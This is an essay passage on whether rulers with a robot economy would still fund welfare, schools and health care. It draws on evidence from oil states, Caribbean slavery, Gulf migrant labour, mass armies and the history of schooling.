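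In oil-rich countries where a movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal, but the results for primary schools were mixed. Countries without oil showed no consistent improvement, probably because they couldn't afford welfare on top of fighting the rebels. Oil states whose rebels wanted to break away showed no consistent improvement either. Eibl and Hertog argue that a better national health service does little to win over people who want their own country, and that governments often withdraw services from rebellious regions as a punishment.

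The finding held for left-wing movements but not for a small, mixed group of religious and fascist ones, perhaps because the left demanded redistribution. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with income from minerals or foreign aid, though those sums were much smaller. Rebellions don't happen at random, so something else about these countries might explain part of the improvement. Repression also increased after every kind of threat, so the people who gained clinics were policed more heavily.

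A robot economy, like oil, would let a ruler pay for hospitals without taxing anybody. If Eibl and Hertog are right, she would be most likely to pay for them when her people could plausibly overthrow her. People who only wanted their province to secede would be less likely to get them.

### Could people go on relying on the threat of revolt?

Drago and Laine accept this finding but have three objections to relying on it. One is that a frightened ruler still has no economic reason to care about the people, so the incentive to neglect them remains. This is true, but it makes little difference to a sick child whether the ruler provides a clinic because he values the child's future work or because he fears the parents.

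Their second objection, that a ruler can always go back to repression, fits Oman's experience less well. Left-wing movements had almost disappeared there by the late 1970s, but Eibl and Hertog found the government still providing generous services more than forty years later. They argue that welfare tends to last, partly because taking it away would give opponents something to unite around. Oman's rulers also never became entirely safe. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and a monthly payment to people looking for work.

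Their strongest objection is that AI and armed drones would make repression easier. Eibl and Hertog's own theory supports this objection, because it holds that rulers pay for welfare partly to avoid the risks of repression: the security forces may defect, or the conflict may spread. Qaboos took power when the rebels seemed to be winning. With an army of obedient drones, his father might have stayed in power even with only three schools in the country.

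Oil states can't show how rulers would treat people if they needed no one at all. Qaboos of Oman and Obiang of Equatorial Guinea could do without most people's labour, but both still depended on some people. Qaboos relied on his own soldiers, British officers and, later, Iranian troops. Obiang has needed guards, foreign oil companies and foreign customers.

### Norway and the argument about oil and democracy

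Drago and Laine prefer Norway's way of handling oil. The Norwegian state gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and it has built up an investment fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when they wrote, or more than $300,000 per citizen. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who has advised Norway's finance ministry and is cautious about whether other countries could copy this approach. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, and it had a capable civil service and little corruption.

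Norway also differs from an automated state in that its government has never stopped needing a healthy, educated workforce. Even if 30 per cent of its revenue comes from oil, much of the rest comes from taxes on what Norwegians earn and buy. Norway shows that voters can make a government share a windfall while it still needs them.

To show that democracy protects people more generally, Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. They say it shows that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies did not. But Masi and Ricciuti studied only 12 developing countries, which didn't include Norway, and mainly measured what happened after the peak of oil discoveries, when new finds began to decline. They reasoned that rulers might then tighten their control over the oil that was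 left.

They also compared each country with an imaginary twin. Most of the 12 became less democratic than their twins in the long run, and the average difference was 8 per cent. Only India and Colombia had scored highly for democracy before the peak, and neither changed significantly afterwards.

Two countries provide very little evidence, and neither depended on oil. In the years before their peaks, income from all natural resources was about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia, compared with 40 per cent in the Republic of Congo. These two cases therefore can't show that a democracy would survive if its government stopped needing taxpayers. Some of the twins are also implausible. Viet Nam is a one-party communist state, but about two-thirds of its twin consisted of Bulgaria and Mali, which both became democracies around 1990. The comparison therefore implies that Viet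 Nam would be a democracy today if its oil discoveries hadn't peaked in 1975.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argue that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over short periods, so lasting differences between those countries, such as their colonial history, could be the real cause of dictatorship in the ones with oil. When they followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for oil or minerals to undermine democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that these two centuries should not be treated as a single period, because foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until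 the 1970s, and oil started to help dictators survive only after governments took control of it.

If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is who receives the money, so whether a ruler owns the robots would matter more than whether the robots exist. But even a proven loss of democracy wouldn't show that people went hungry. Brock Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. Their democratic institutions weakened, but average income and education rose and fewer infants died.

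Some of these gains may have come from jobs that resource money created, or from governments that still wanted productive citizens. Smith's average also covers countries as different as Oman and Equatorial Guinea, so it is weak evidence about the worst a particular ruler might do.

### Sugar planters who bought adults

Caribbean sugar planters needed a lot of labour, but for most of the eighteenth century they didn't need children. To raise an enslaved child, a planter had to feed her for years before she could do much work, lose some of her mother's work, and accept that she might die young. He could instead buy an adult from a slave ship, and many planters decided that this was cheaper. They worked pregnant women in the fields, and a great many babies died.

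Roughly a million captives landed in Jamaica, though traders sold some on to other colonies. In 1834, when Britain began to end slavery there, about 310,000 enslaved people lived on the island. Fewer than 400,000 captives landed in the territory that became the United States, yet almost 4 million people were enslaved there in 1860. The historian Michael Tadman, in *The Demographic Cost of Sugar* (2000), argues that sugar explains much of the difference. Sugar work was exceptionally hard, and sugar planters bought more men than women. Enslaved populations usually shrank where sugar was the main crop, even in Louisiana, but grew in most of the American South.

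Planters tried to encourage births when they thought the supply of enslaved adults might end. As the campaign against the slave trade grew in the late 1780s, some began to reward midwives and the mothers of surviving babies. Jamaican law relieved some women with many children of hard labour. Sasha Turner's *Contested Bodies* (2017) describes these efforts and how they gave planters more control over women's lives. Britain banned the trade in 1807, but Jamaica's enslaved population kept falling until emancipation, so these measures did too little or came too late.

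This is good evidence that instrumental need can affect whether a ruler supports families, though it also shows how little protection the need provides. The planters had always needed workers, but they took an interest in keeping children alive only when they expected to lose their supply of workers from West Africa. Until then, West African families had raised those workers and received nothing for it. No foreign parliament could ban the supply of robots that build themselves, so a ruler with such a workforce would never have the planters' reason to start supporting families.

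### Migrants in the Gulf

The Gulf states also rely on adults raised in other countries, although these workers come for wages and can usually go home. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A builder from Nepal arrives in his twenties, already raised and schooled. He usually earns too little to be allowed to bring his family, and he is unlikely to stay once he is too old to work. The host country therefore pays for very little of his childhood and usually none of his old age.

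Under the Gulf's sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on his employer, and governments have sometimes removed large groups for political reasons. When Yemen refused to support the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia withdrew Yemeni workers' special status, and more than 800,000 went home within months. After the war, Kuwait drove out most of its Palestinians, whose leaders it accused of siding with Iraq. Both countries could do this because they could recruit Egyptians and Indians instead.

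Rulers who rely on foreign workers still need some country to raise them, and those countries sometimes use this as leverage. In 2018 the Philippines stopped its citizens from taking jobs in Kuwait after a murdered Filipina maid was found in a freezer there. It lifted the ban a few months later, when Kuwait agreed that domestic workers could keep their passports and phones. A ruler who used robots instead would not have to negotiate such an agreement.

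Some Gulf rulers have recruited foreigners to their security forces as well. Bahrain's police, who helped to suppress an uprising in 2011, included many men from Pakistan and elsewhere. A ruler may expect such men to be more willing to fire on a crowd, since they have no relatives in it. But the ruler still has to pay them and relies on other countries to raise them.

Migrants do most of the work in Qatar's private economy, yet citizens get free schooling, generous benefits and secure government jobs. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens also work for the state, in many cases because the government wanted to give them an income more than it wanted the work done. These governments therefore do not support people according to how much they need their labour.

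Citizens receive support for other reasons. They are relatives, subjects and possible rebels, and there are few enough of them for an oil state to support comfortably. Eibl and Hertog found that revolutionary movements led rulers to expand welfare quickly in other Arabian monarchies too, including ones without a British presence or a palace coup. This is the most hopeful historical evidence for people whom robots might replace, since whole populations live well on income that their own work did little to produce. But Gulf rulers also staff much of their governments and armies with citizens, and a robot workforce would remove that need along with the need for migrants.

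### Mass armies and the taxes that paid for them

If rulers supported people because they needed them, support should have grown when the need grew. War provides some evidence that it did. When Britain recruited soldiers to fight the Boers in South Africa in 1899, the army rejected many volunteers as too small or too ill. An official inquiry followed, and by 1907 Parliament had allowed local councils to pay for school meals and required them to arrange medical inspections for schoolchildren. Reformers had asked for these measures for years, but worries about the army helped persuade people who otherwise cared little about hungry children.

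In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage looked for a similar pattern in two centuries of tax rates from 20 countries. Countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than countries that stayed out. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Giving more people the vote had much less effect.

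Scheve and Stasavage explain this through ideas of fairness. Many people thought that if the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it should at least take some of rich men's money. Governments also needed the money to fight, but earlier expensive wars had not led to such steep taxes.

The effect didn't always last. By 1925 the American top rate had fallen to 25 per cent, before another war pushed it up to 94. Scheve and Stasavage think mass armies are unlikely to return, because modern weapons have made them less useful. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which they wrote with Massimiliano Onorato, covers the forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways let governments move and feed huge armies in the nineteenth century, but precise long-range weapons made such armies less attractive in the late twentieth.

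So rulers have already lost much of their need for soldiers. Top tax rates fell in most rich countries after the 1970s, but welfare states survived. Britain stopped calling men up for national service in 1960 and still has its National Health Service. An older example is the United States' Civil War pensions. According to Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), about 28 per cent of American men aged 65 or over were receiving them in 1910, when hardly any could have fought again. Politicians had found that generous pensions won votes.

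This suggests that support can outlast a ruler's original reason for giving it. But these governments still needed workers, taxpayers and votes after they stopped needing millions of infantrymen, so it doesn't show what would happen if every reason disappeared at once.

### Schools that taught obedience

Schooling should be the most vulnerable form of support if rulers pay for it only to get workers and soldiers. *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Xavier Jaravel, Torsten Persson and Dorothée Rouzet, found some evidence for the military motive in data on European countries over about 150 years and on a wider group of countries since the Second World War. Governments invested more in education when they faced a military threat. The pattern held when the economists used rivalries in a country's neighbourhood to measure the threat, which makes it less likely that the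 country's own politics explained both the threat and the investment.

France is the usual example of a military threat leading a state to educate its people. Many French politicians blamed their defeat by Prussia in 1871 partly on Prussia's better schools, and within about a decade France had made primary education free and compulsory. But a military threat gives rulers a reason to improve schools only if educated people help to win wars. A ruler with a robot army would respond to a dangerous neighbour by building more robots.

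Agustina Paglayan argues instead that many autocrats built schools to teach poor children to obey. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she used data from 109 countries over 200 years and found that becoming a democracy had, on average, little or no effect on primary school enrolment. In about three-quarters of countries, autocrats had already given most children access to primary school before the country became a democracy.

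Paglayan tested this in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) and found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After a civil war in Chile in 1859, the government expanded it most in the provinces that had rebelled. That choice makes more sense if the government wanted to prevent another rebellion than if it mainly wanted skilled workers.

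If Paglayan is right, a ruler who no longer needed workers could still keep schools open. Eibl and Hertog cite her earlier research to explain why oil rulers are willing to risk educating people. But Sultan Said wanted obedience as much as any of the governments Paglayan describes, and he thought schools would destroy it. Whether a ruler with robots kept schools open might therefore depend on whether the ruler expected them to encourage obedience or destroy it.

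The schools might also be worse. Children can learn to sit still, respect the flag and repeat the official history without learning much mathematics, and Paglayan thinks the original purpose of teaching obedience helps explain why many school systems still teach so few skills. A state that needs human engineers has to let some pupils learn to question things. Robot engineers would remove that need, so the state could drop physics, keep the lessons on loyalty and spend much less on teachers.

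The rulers Paglayan describes also needed peasants to pay taxes and their sons to serve in the army, so a rebellion took away revenue and recruits as well as threatening the government. A ruler whose revenue and army came from robots would lose neither if a poor province rebelled. She would have a reason to teach its children obedience only if they might grow up to threaten her, and if her drones could put down any revolt, she could stop paying for their schools.
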